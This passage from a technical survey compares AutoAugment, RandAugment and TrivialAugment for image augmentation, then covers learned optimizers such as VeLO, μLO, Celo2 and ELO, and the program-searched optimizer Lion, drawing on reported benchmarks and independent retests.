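$$x' = o(x;m),\qquad o\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal O),\quad m\sim\mathrm{Uniform}\{0,1,\dots,30\}.$$

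The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, along with the cost of each search. TrivialAugment needs no search.

| Dataset | Network | AutoAugment | RandAugment | TrivialAugment | AutoAugment's search | RandAugment's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 5 training runs |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.2 | same policy | 5 training runs |
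| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.6 | same policy | 5 training runs |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 | same policy | 8 training runs |
| SVHN (core set) | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1,000 GPU-hours | 4 training runs |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 15,000 GPU-hours | up to 18 training runs |

Based on Müller and Hutter's timings, AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 search would take 1,600 hours, while RandAugment's five runs with Wide-ResNet-28-10 would take about 25 hours on the same type of graphics card.

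The results come from different teams' code, so small gaps between them mean little. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with standard augmentation reached 77.2 percent accuracy in Müller and Hutter's code and 76.3 percent in AutoAugment's, so TrivialAugment's gain over its baseline is smaller than AutoAugment's. RandAugment's lead on SVHN disappeared when Müller and Hutter reran it in their code, where it scored 98.06 percent.

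AutoAugment still outperformed RandAugment in a few tests. With only 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it reached 87.7 percent on Wide-ResNet-28-10, compared with 86.8 for RandAugment. AutoAugment's search had used the same amount of data, so this lead is consistent with the criticism of the proxy task. On COCO, a test of locating objects in photographs, AutoAugment scored 40.4 and 42.1 with two networks, and RandAugment scored 40.1 and 41.9. AutoAugment had extra operations designed for the boxes around objects, so its lead may come from a better list of operations. TrivialAugment did not work on object detection without tuning, and Müller and Hutter recommend it only for image classification.

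### Cheaper searches

Two groups cut AutoAugment's search compute on CIFAR-10 about a thousandfold in 2019, so compute was not the main obstacle either. *Population Based Augmentation* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2019) trained 16 networks in parallel. Every three epochs, networks in the worst quarter copied the weights and augmentation settings of networks in the best quarter, and the program then randomly altered the copied settings. This produced a schedule of augmentations after 5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. *Fast AutoAugment* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) trained networks without learned augmentation, then searched for policies that altered held-out images in ways the networks could still classify correctly. This avoided a separate training run for each candidate policy, and the search took 3.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and 450 on ImageNet.

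Population Based Augmentation and Fast AutoAugment roughly matched AutoAugment, with some exceptions. On CIFAR-100, PyramidNet had an error of 10.7 percent with AutoAugment, 10.9 with Population Based Augmentation and 11.7 with Fast AutoAugment. On ImageNet, ResNet-200 had an error of 20.0 percent with AutoAugment and 19.4 with Fast AutoAugment. Neither newer method showed a consistent advantage over RandAugment, which was published the same year.

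Lim and colleagues also searched with the full CIFAR datasets and the final networks, which lowered the error by at most 0.3 points compared with a policy from the small proxy task. This test is indirect because their score does not measure how well a network learns from augmented images. Müller and Hutter ran a more direct test by training a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with all 90 combinations of RandAugment's two settings. The best combination reached 96.42 percent accuracy, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62 percent in a single run. The proxy task can explain why AutoAugment's distortions were too weak for large networks, but on CIFAR-10 even a search without a proxy did not beat random choice.

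### What the learned policy added

In the most informative comparison, Müller and Hutter gave TrivialAugment exactly AutoAugment's list of operations and ran both in the same code with Wide-ResNet-28-10. AutoAugment's learned policy scored 97.31 percent on CIFAR-10, 82.91 on CIFAR-100 and 97.99 on the SVHN core set. TrivialAugment's uniform random choice scored 97.55, 83.34 and 98.04. The margins of error overlap on all three, so the experiment detected no benefit from the learned probabilities, pairings and strengths. Most of the gain from augmentation must have come from the human-chosen list and its ranges of strength, which both methods shared.

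AutoAugment's learned policy did beat random ones in the original paper, but those random policies were less varied than TrivialAugment's. When Cubuk and colleagues replaced the learned policy with random ones, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.6 to 3.1 percent, no better than cutout alone. Each random policy fixed 25 pairs of operations and their strengths for the whole training run, whereas TrivialAugment draws a new operation and strength for every image. The greater variety is probably what helps, since the AutoAugment paper also found that accuracy improved as the number of sub-policies grew to about 20. Architecture search can similarly beat one randomly drawn architecture and still do little better than a stronger random baseline.

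Changing the list of operations had a clearer effect. When Müller and Hutter added blurring, smoothing and two kinds of mirroring to AutoAugment's list, TrivialAugment lost about half of its gain over standard augmentation on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The ranges of strength can also matter. Widening them by hand, for example from 30 to 135 degrees of rotation, raised Wide-ResNet-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.5 to 84.3 percent. That gain is slightly larger than AutoAugment's over standard augmentation in the same code, but the wider ranges made no difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly hurt a smaller network. The list does not have to be very precise, however. Removing 4 of RandAugment's 14 operations at random left accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to its original level.

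To some extent, the searches taught people which operations matter, and the simple rules inherited the lesson. Cubuk and colleagues say that the idea of a shared strength in RandAugment came from Population Based Augmentation, whose learned strengths rose together during training. AutoAugment also learned to invert colors often on SVHN, where a digit can be lighter or darker than its background, and almost never on CIFAR-10. Müller and Hutter's results are consistent with this difference, but the effect is tiny: removing inversion from AutoAugment's list raised TrivialAugment's accuracy by 0.08 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.07 on SVHN.

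The searches also favored different operations. Ho and colleagues' schedule for CIFAR-10 used inversion often, while AutoAugment's policy for the same dataset consisted mostly of color changes and rarely used shearing. RandAugment tested operations by adding them one at a time to random subsets of its list. Rotation helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points on average, followed by shearing. Most color changes made almost no difference, and one of them, posterizing, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. This test left out standard cropping and mirroring, which may have made the geometric operations look more useful than they normally are. Still, if good policies can favor such different operations, the policies are weak evidence about which ones a network needs.

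### What training code uses now

Common training libraries now include the simple rules. PyTorch's *TrivialAugmentWide* implements Müller and Hutter's rule with the wider strength ranges, and its documentation calls it "dataset-independent". The Ultralytics guide for the YOLO26 vision models still has a setting for automatic augmentation. In an earlier version of that documentation, hosted by DagsHub, RandAugment is the default for image classification and AutoAugment is an option. AutoAugment therefore remains available as a ready-made policy that users can select without running a search.

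Researchers are still trying to improve on uniform random choice, often by adapting augmentation during training, as in *Ctrl-A* (2026). The gains can be small. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) adjusts the augmentation to each image without a search and reports 78.31 percent accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about a quarter of a percentage point above TrivialAugment's result.

In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) asked language models to write new augmentation operations as code instead of choosing them from a list. They compared this code with the best of 6,000 random combinations of library operations. After 20 epochs of training, the best generated code reached 88.8 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.2 for the best library combination and 80.4 for TrivialAugment. On CIFAR-100, the best of ten candidates from an unmodified language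 model beat the best library combination by 8 points.

The comparison has two problems that weaken its support for the view that the list matters most. Twenty epochs is too short for strong augmentation to improve accuracy, and RandAugment with default settings did worse than no augmentation. Shrestha and colleagues also picked the finalists by their accuracy after one epoch. On both CIFAR datasets, with the main network, that score barely correlated with accuracy after 20 epochs. Choosing the top of 6,000 candidates this way favors whatever learns fastest in the first epoch, so the library operations may have lost because of how the finalists were chosen. Training a few random candidates from the 6,000 for the full 20 epochs could settle this, but the team did not run that control.

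## A learned optimizer trained at large scale: VeLO and its successors

AutoAugment chose among operations that people had listed, whereas a learned optimizer's update rule comes from training. Researchers had learned simple update rules for simple networks in the 1990s, and Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks in 2016. They used a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to update each weight separately. To train it, they calculated gradients through the steps of a training run using backpropagation, the standard method. Later teams added more levels to the optimizer and trained it on more varied tasks. To train VeLO, Metz and colleagues at Google used about a hundred times as much compute and a thousand times as many tasks as in their previous attempt.

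### How VeLO computes an update

VeLO works on two levels. On the lower level, a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units calculates the change to each weight. Its inputs are about 30 numbers derived from the weight, its gradient and several running averages. Adam keeps one average of the gradient, while VeLO keeps three, with decay constants of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. It also keeps an average of the squared gradient, and further averages over the rows and columns of each weight matrix. The tiny network outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *μLO*, write the resulting update as

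$$w_t = w_{t-1} - 0.001\,\alpha_W\, d\, e^{0.001\,m} ,$$

where $\alpha_W$ is a learning rate for the whole matrix $W$. The two constants keep the first steps small.

A network with four units per layer is too simple to suit every layer of every model, so an upper-level recurrent network with 512 units produces a separate set of weights for the small network, along with $\alpha_W$, for each weight matrix. The recurrent network runs only once per matrix, which keeps computation down because a model has far fewer matrices than weights. Its inputs include statistics of the running averages, measures of whether the loss is rising or falling, and the fraction of the run completed, which VeLO needs the planned number of steps to calculate.

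Meta-training produced a learning-rate schedule that nobody had programmed, with a rapid warm-up and a gradual decay. Step sizes also differed between matrices, sometimes by a factor of a million within the same model.

### Why backpropagation fails over long runs

Most earlier teams scored an optimizer during meta-training by its average training loss over a run. Metz and colleagues used the training loss at the end of the run, $L(\theta)=\ell_N(w_N)$, where $\theta$ is the optimizer's own weights and $N$ is the number of steps. This led to lower final losses, although the loss sometimes stopped falling or rose in the middle of a run.

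To improve $\theta$ by backpropagation, a program has to trace how a change in $\theta$ affects every step, and how each step affects all later ones. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \ell_N}{\partial w_N}\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{N}\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial w_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial \theta} .$$

The problem comes from the product in brackets, where each factor is a matrix that describes how a small difference in the weights before a step changes the weights after it. Over 2,000 steps, a difference that grows by 1 percent per step becomes about 440 million times larger, while one that shrinks by 1 percent per step falls to about two billionths of its original size. The gradient therefore tends to explode or vanish. Even an exact gradient can be of little use, because the final loss is extremely sensitive to $\theta$ and the slope at one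 point is a poor guide to the wider trend. Backpropagation also needs a lot of memory to store the intermediate states of the run.

Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies instead. This method smooths the loss by averaging it over random changes to $\theta$, and estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss from complete training runs:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\epsilon_i\Big[L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\Big],\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I) .$$

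Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes and $P$ is the number of pairs of runs. For each pair, the program trains one network with noise added to the optimizer's weights $\theta$ and another with the same noise subtracted, using the same starting point and data for both. It then moves $\theta$ toward the version that ended with the lower loss, in proportion to the difference in loss. This requires no derivatives of the training run, but two complete runs yield only one number for updating all the weights, so the estimate is noisy and the method needs a huge number of runs.

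### The meta-training run

Meta-training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months. Between 1,000 and 4,000 chips, most of them otherwise idle, ran for about four weeks in data centers around the world. The tasks were small image classifiers, image compressors, language models and even other learned optimizers, with randomly chosen sizes, datasets and activation functions. Large tasks would have taken too long, so the sampling mostly favored fast ones. Runs lasted at most 20,000 steps until the final phase, when the limit rose to 200,000.

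Metz and colleagues intervened throughout the training run, changing the batch size, the learning rate and the mix of tasks. When some test tasks began to diverge, they returned to an earlier copy of the optimizer and doubled the batch size. They describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they could make only one attempt at full scale. The tasks were also so small that the chips' matrix units ran at less than 10 percent of capacity.

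### VeLO's results and stated limits

The team tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that could each be trained on one chip in under an hour. They ran VeLO for 10,000 steps and measured how many steps Adam, with its learning rate tuned for each task, needed to reach the same training loss. Adam needed more steps on every task, more than four times as many on about half of them, and more than 16 times as many on 14 percent. On over 85 percent of the tasks, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. However, these tasks were similar to those in meta-training, and the comparison measured steps rather than time.

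VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger workloads from MLCommons. The exception was a network that predicts properties of molecules.

Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO's performance relative to other optimizers fell once models had more than about 500 million parameters. Few of the meta-training tasks used models even a twentieth of that size. On a Vision Transformer with 650 million parameters, VeLO did worse than a version of Adam that had been tuned for more than a year. Many training runs of a language model with 100 million parameters diverged until the team added weight decay, which gave VeLO a setting to tune. With 8 billion parameters, training was unstable even with weight decay. VeLO also did worse than an untuned Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer that saves memory, at the same number of steps, although Adafactor used batches a quarter of the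 size.

VeLO had similar trouble with long runs. On a network for materials chemistry, it was far better than tuned Adam up to about 150,000 steps, but did worse from 200,000 steps on. The K2 team's 32-billion-parameter model trained for 1.1 million steps. VeLO also struggled to continue a run past its planned end, which laboratories often need to do when they train a finished model further on new data.

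### An independent test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, run at their default settings, on four MLCommons workloads: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs and predicting molecular properties. Its three main findings contradicted the original claims about VeLO.

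They found that VeLO did need tuning, because the planned number of steps strongly affected the result. They tried the step count that would fill the allowed time and one 25 percent lower. VeLO reached the target training loss on the advertising task only with the lower count, and on the molecule task only with the higher one.

After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task. On ImageNet, its training loss was 0.105, while Adam's was 0.047.

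VeLO was slower than Adam at lowering the training loss. MLCommons scores optimizers on how quickly they reach targets across a set of workloads, and an optimizer that is the fastest on every workload scores 1. For training targets, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19.

On validation targets, which measure performance on held-out data, VeLO had the best score by clock time at 0.71, compared with 0.49 for NAdamW and 0.24 for Adam. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO benefited from being slow. Several workloads were prone to overfitting, and VeLO took fewer steps in the same time, which is similar to stopping training early. That may be right, but users care about performance on held-out data, so this result is better for VeLO than the three findings suggest.

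The molecule task shows how much such comparisons depend on the baseline optimizer's settings. It was the only MLCommons workload on which VeLO did worse than tuned Adam in the original tests. Rezk and colleagues left Adam untuned, and in their tests it was the only workload on which VeLO had the lowest training loss. Four workloads are also too few to settle how VeLO performs in general. But the enormous amount of compute used to meta-train VeLO could be worthwhile only if the optimizer worked reliably on new problems without tuning, and Rezk and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that it does.

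### Running cost

A learned optimizer also has to run a small network for every weight at every step. Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *PyLO*, measured how long this takes on one A100 GPU, before and after writing custom GPU programs, called kernels, for the calculation. The table gives times in milliseconds per training step.

| Model | Calculating the gradients | Adam's update | VeLO's update before | VeLO's update after |
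|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, 87 million parameters | 55.7 | 4.9 | 585.1 | 113.6 |
| Language model, 356 million parameters | 589.7 | 20.1 | 2,378.9 | 284.4 |

The plain version wrote the 30 or so inputs for every weight to the GPU's main memory and launched a long series of separate operations on them. Moving this data took much longer than the arithmetic. The custom kernels calculate the inputs as they need them and keep them in the fastest memory on the chip. For the language model, this cut a full training step with VeLO from 4.9 times the length of a step with Adam to 1.4 times.

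These tests used small batches, which make the optimizer look slow. An update takes the same time at any batch size, so its share of each training step falls as batches grow. Dividing the update among several GPUs reduces that share further. With a language model of 125 million parameters on four H100 GPUs, Janson and colleagues cut the extra time to 13 percent of a step with Adam. Metz and colleagues had estimated that the extra computation would be about 2 percent for a model with 540 billion parameters spread over thousands of chips. The extra time was therefore a real obstacle for anyone who tried VeLO with ordinary software, but better software can remove most of it.

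Janson and colleagues also point to more mundane obstacles. The original code ran only in JAX, a framework that most researchers do not use, and was mixed in with the code for meta-training. In their own tests, VeLO did slightly better than tuned Adam. The language model's final loss was 2.89 with VeLO and 2.91 with Adam, and the Vision Transformer's accuracy on ImageNet was 78.4 percent with VeLO and 77.2 percent with Adam. Both models were within the size limit that Metz and colleagues had stated.

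### μLO: a scaling rule for wider networks

Thérien and colleagues addressed VeLO's trouble with large models by changing how updates scale with a network's width. Suppose a hidden unit has $n$ inputs, and training changes each incoming weight by a similar small amount, with the same sign as its input. These changes add up, so the unit's output shifts by about $n$ times that amount. An update that is safe in a narrow network can therefore be far too large in a wide one.

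The remedy is the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which theorists had already worked out for Adam and plain gradient descent. For a hidden layer, the update becomes

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \frac{1}{n}\Big(0.001\,\alpha_W\, d\, e^{0.001\,m}\Big) ,$$

and the rule also adjusts the starting weights and the output layer. Thérien and colleagues proved that this scaling suits VeLO's design and that of a simpler learned optimizer. They then meta-trained optimizers on image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, for runs of 1,000 steps. The resulting optimizers, called μLOs, worked much better on wider networks than versions meta-trained with the same compute but without the rule. They also coped with networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as those in meta-training, which the theory had not predicted.

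A run 25 times as long is still only 25,000 steps. When Janson and colleagues used a μLO to train a Vision Transformer for 150,000 steps, training diverged after 65,000, and accuracy peaked at 62.1 percent. Adding a hand-designed learning-rate schedule kept training stable to the end and raised accuracy to 71 percent, below Adam's 77.2 percent.

### Celo2: meta-training in 4.5 GPU-hours

Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues published Celo in 2025. It needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training and beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of tasks, but it did not work well on large models. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, attribute this to its learned schedule. Celo2 learns only the direction of the update and leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. For a weight matrix $W$, the update is

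$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{O_t}{\lVert O_t\rVert_{\text{rms}}}+\lambda W_t\right),\qquad O_t=\mathrm{NS}\big(f_\theta(F_t)\big) .$$

The learned network $f_\theta$, with two layers of eight units, turns the inputs $F_t$ into a proposed change for each weight. The function $\mathrm{NS}$ applies Muon's orthogonalization step, which makes the change act about equally strongly in every direction. The division sets the typical size of the change to 1, so only the learning rate $\eta_t$ controls the step size. The term $\lambda W_t$ is AdamW's weight decay. AdamW updates the weights that do not form matrices.

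Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. In chip-hours, this is roughly 650,000 times less than for VeLO, though the chips differ. The tasks were tiny networks that classify images of 8 by 8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The team also used a faster form of evolution strategies, which updates the optimizer after every 50 steps instead of waiting for the end of the run. For segment $k$ of a run, with loss $L_k$, the estimate is

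$$\hat g_k=\frac{1}{2\sigma P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon_{i,j}\Big)\Big[L_k(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_{i,k})-L_k(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_{i,k})\Big] .$$

The loss in a late segment also depends on the noise added in earlier ones, because that noise changed the network's weights. To account for this, the formula multiplies the difference in loss by the sum of all the noise so far. A run of 2,000 steps now yields 40 updates instead of one.

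Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the meta-training tasks, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW and VeLO. On a Vision Transformer, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. On Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving early, Celo2 did about as well as AdamW. It needs more memory than Adam, and orthogonalization makes it take about 1.3 times as long.

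A comparison with Muon by Moudgil and colleagues, on a language model with 124 million parameters, helps show how much of this success comes from the learned part. One version of Celo2 matched Muon except that it orthogonalized the output of its learned network instead of a running average of the gradient. This version was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, a very small difference. The standard version of Celo2 ended behind Muon at 3.3679.

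The hand-designed parts had larger effects. In a version of Celo2 without orthogonalization, adding normalization lowered the loss on a 30-million-parameter language model from 3.961 to 3.812. Randomly rescaling the tasks during meta-training, another hand-designed technique, lowered it from 4.417 to 3.812. Although the learned weights came only from training on tiny images, the team used this same language model to choose the size of the learned network and other settings, so they had fitted the design to language modeling.

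The learned rule still contributes something beyond orthogonalization and AdamW. Celo2-base, a simpler version that uses the learned rule for all weights and omits both, was stable on the 124-million-parameter model.

### ELO: learning from an expert optimizer

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a method for meta-training optimizers for long runs. Meta-training normally starts every run from random weights, so it uses much of its compute on the early steps, which the optimizer soon handles well. ELO saves the state of each run at its lowest loss and starts some later runs from that state. This trains the optimizer more on the late stages, where it tends to fail.

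Starting from late stages made meta-training unstable, so Huang and colleagues added a hand-designed optimizer as an expert. At each step, both optimizers propose new weights, and the program mixes them:

$$w_{n+1}=(1-\rho)\,w_{n+1}^{\text{expert}}+\rho\,w_{n+1}^{\text{learned}},\qquad \mathcal L=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\rho\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}} .$$

The imitation loss compares the direction and size of the two updates. The share $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, so the learned optimizer at first only copies the expert and by the end trains only to lower the task's loss. It can therefore in principle surpass the expert. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, while a simpler learned optimizer did better with AdamW.

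Meta-training took less than seven hours on an H100 GPU. Celo2 trained this way beat tuned AdamW on every task, including image classification. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it was still better than the original Celo2, but Muon reached the lowest loss. This looks like another gain that faded with scale, though the largest model also trained on fewer tokens per parameter than the smaller ones, so size may not be the only reason.

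### The advocates' case

Supporters of learned optimizers can argue that the idea is sound and that VeLO failed because of how its makers built and trained it. Each of its main weaknesses now has a specific explanation and at least a partial remedy. Its updates did not scale properly with width, which μP corrects. Its meta-training covered little of the late stages of long runs, which ELO adds. It was slow mainly because of its software. Celo2 does better than VeLO on large models after a few hours of meta-training on one GPU, so VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months are a poor guide to how much compute a learned optimizer needs. Thérien and colleagues also argue that no theory shows Adam or any other hand-designed optimizer to be the best possible, so there may be plenty of room for improvement.

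VeLO and its successors are strong evidence that learned optimizers can work on large models. They are weaker evidence that learning will overtake human design, because people designed most of the remedies. VeLO was meant to replace the whole optimizer, including the schedule and the tuning. Celo2 leaves both to people and takes its orthogonalization from Muon, a competing human-designed optimizer. Advocates could reply that people also build new optimizers from parts of old ones, and that a learned part is worth having if it improves the whole. So far, Celo2's advantage over Muon is tiny at 124 million parameters, and at 1.3 billion even the version with expert guidance is behind Muon.

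Independent evidence is also scarce. Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University co-authored all five projects in this revival (μLO, Celo, Celo2, ELO and PyLO), and their results need an outside test like the one Rezk and colleagues gave VeLO.

The best remaining argument for learned optimizers is that nobody has combined the new designs with large-scale meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues deliberately kept meta-training small and suggest that richer tasks could improve the results. A fair test would be to meta-train a Celo2-style optimizer on much larger language models and compare it with Muon at several billion parameters, tuning both equally. This would take far more than 4.5 GPU-hours, but could still take far less compute than VeLO did.

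## Lion: an optimizer found by searching over programs

Searching over short programs is a third approach, between designing an update rule by hand and training a network to act as one. It produces a formula that people can read, edit and paste into ordinary training code, with no extra network to run at every step. Google researchers worked on this approach for several years before they found Lion, the best-known optimizer to come out of automated search.

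### Two earlier searches

*Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) used a controller like NASNet's to write update rules. The controller picked two inputs, a function to apply to each, and a way to combine the results, and it could feed the output into another round. The inputs included the gradient, running averages of its powers, and Adam's complete updates. Each candidate rule trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. A search usually finished within a day on 100 CPUs.

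Many of the sampled rules contained the product $\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$, which is 1 where the gradient $g$ points the same way as its running average $m$ and $-1$ where it does not. One of them, PowerSign, updates the weights by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t)}\,g_t ,$$

so a step is 2.7 times larger when the two agree and 2.7 times smaller when they disagree. PowerSign raised the BLEU score of a translation system from 24.5 to 25.0 compared with Adam. On a small language-modeling dataset it did worse than Adam, with a perplexity of 64.8 against 63.3.

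In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove human-designed building blocks. Their programs consist of three functions, which set up the variables, make a prediction and learn from the error. The programs can use 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, which do not include derivatives. Evolution started from empty programs. Good programs are extremely rare in this space, whereas nearly all random architectures in the DARTS space are good. Even after the team restricted the operations and fixed the program length, only about one random program in ten million fit a straight-line relationship as well as the standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

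With a restricted set of operations, evolution rediscovered a two-layer network trained by backpropagation. With the full set, it produced a program that told pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart with 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network. Convolutional networks are far more accurate, but the search space could not express a convolution. An evolved program might also use an unrelated quantity as its learning rate because the value happened to suit the search tasks, and Real and colleagues had to find such lines and replace them with tunable constants.

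### The search for Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched only for the optimizer but let it be a program of any length. The program receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returns an update and new values for the stored variables. Each line applies one of about 45 mathematical functions. Unlike Bello's controller, which had to use running averages that people had defined, these programs could change how the averages were computed.

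A mutation inserts a random line, deletes a line, or changes one variable or constant. The best of two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW, so the team filled the starting population with copies of AdamW. Evolution then beat random search and tuning AdamW's constants, even though both received four times as much compute. At least on the proxy tasks, the improvement therefore came from more than adjusting numbers in a known rule.

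The proxy tasks were a three-layer Vision Transformer trained on a tenth of ImageNet and a two-layer language model. Each took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. Before any training, a checker discarded invalid programs and reused earlier scores for equivalent programs, so only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each search needed a training run. The searches took about 3,000 chip-days in total, roughly a fortieth of what VeLO's meta-training took.

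Lion was meant for models that needed more than 10,000 times as much computation as the proxy tasks. Chen and colleagues found that scores on the proxy tasks often kept rising after scores on a task about 500 times larger had begun to fall. In half of 50 searches, this happened early on. They responded by testing programs on a task ten times the size of the proxy, moving those that beat the baseline to one a hundred times the size, and discarding the rest.

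### From the raw program to Lion

The program that came through the funnel had 21 lines. Automatic analysis removed those that affected no output and left 12. Apart from weight decay and scaling, the core was

$$c=0.1\,g+0.9\,v,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=-0.109\,g+1.109\,c,\qquad \text{update}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2}} ,$$

where $v$ is a stored variable. People did the rest. Dividing a number by the square root of its square leaves only its sign, so they replaced three lines with one sign function. They removed a limit on the gradient's size and an arcsine, because quality did not drop without them. They also removed a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote.

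The two averages can be merged too. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $v_{\text{new}}\approx0.002\,g+0.998\,v$, an ordinary running average. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants before multiplying, which gave 0.99 instead of 0.998. Lion's average therefore covers about 100 steps, compared with more than 500 in the raw program, so Lion differs slightly from the rule that the search found.

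In the notation used earlier for AdamW, the two rules are

$$\text{AdamW:}\quad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}+\lambda w_t\right),$$

$$\text{Lion:}\quad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t)+\lambda w_t\big),\qquad c_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t ,$$

and Lion then updates its running average as $m_t=\beta_2m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t$, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$. The current gradient thus counts for a tenth of the direction of the step but only a hundredth of the stored average.

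Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same distance $\eta_t$, up or down. AdamW takes smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. If a weight's gradient keeps switching between 1 and $-1$, its average is near zero while the average of its square is 1, so AdamW barely moves the weight, but Lion still takes a full step. Lion therefore needs a lower learning rate, often a tenth of AdamW's, and a correspondingly higher $\lambda$ to keep the same weight decay.

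Lion stores one extra number for each weight instead of AdamW's two, which saves 40 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion weights at four bytes per number. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, training a Vision Transformer took 8 TPU v4 chips with Lion and at least 16 with AdamW. The saving was a by-product, since the search scored programs only on accuracy or perplexity, but it was one reason the team picked this program over others from the search, some of which resembled known optimizers.

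### The original results

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW, or with Adafactor where memory was short.

| Model and test | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.34 | 76.45 |
| Vision Transformer (87 million parameters), ImageNet accuracy | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| The same with strong augmentation | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| BASIC-L, ImageNet accuracy without training on its labels | 85.7 | 88.3 |
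| Image generator, FID (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Language model (7.5 billion parameters), average on 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |

Lion also matched AdamW's results with up to 5 times less training compute for Vision Transformers pre-trained on a Google collection of 300 million images, 2.3 times less for the image generator, and 2 times less for a 731-million-parameter language model trained on books. PowerSign, tested on the same augmented Vision Transformer, reached only 78.95 percent accuracy.

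Two details in the paper narrow these claims. First, the comparisons on Vision Transformers used batches of 4,096 images, the size at which Lion did best, while AdamW did best with 256. Large batches are common in practice, however, because they spread well over many chips. Second, Lion's advantage shrank as the data improved. On a text collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity throughout training. Lion had slightly better task scores, but Chen and colleagues considered perplexity more reliable.

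### Independent comparisons and adoption

Other teams have mostly found Lion about as good as AdamW for language models. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested it on two older language models, BERT and T5. Substituting Lion into existing training code led to numerical failures with BERT. On T5, Lion diverged or did poorly until the team added a rescaling step that T5's usual optimizer includes.

*Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) tuned each optimizer separately on 50-million-parameter models, then trained 2.7-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens. Lion used the fewest GPU-hours and learned fastest at first, but the models trained with AdamW did best on benchmarks. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) also tuned every optimizer it compared. On models of up to 520 million parameters, Lion was at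 most 5 percent slower than AdamW, measured in training tokens, and its disadvantage grew with model size.

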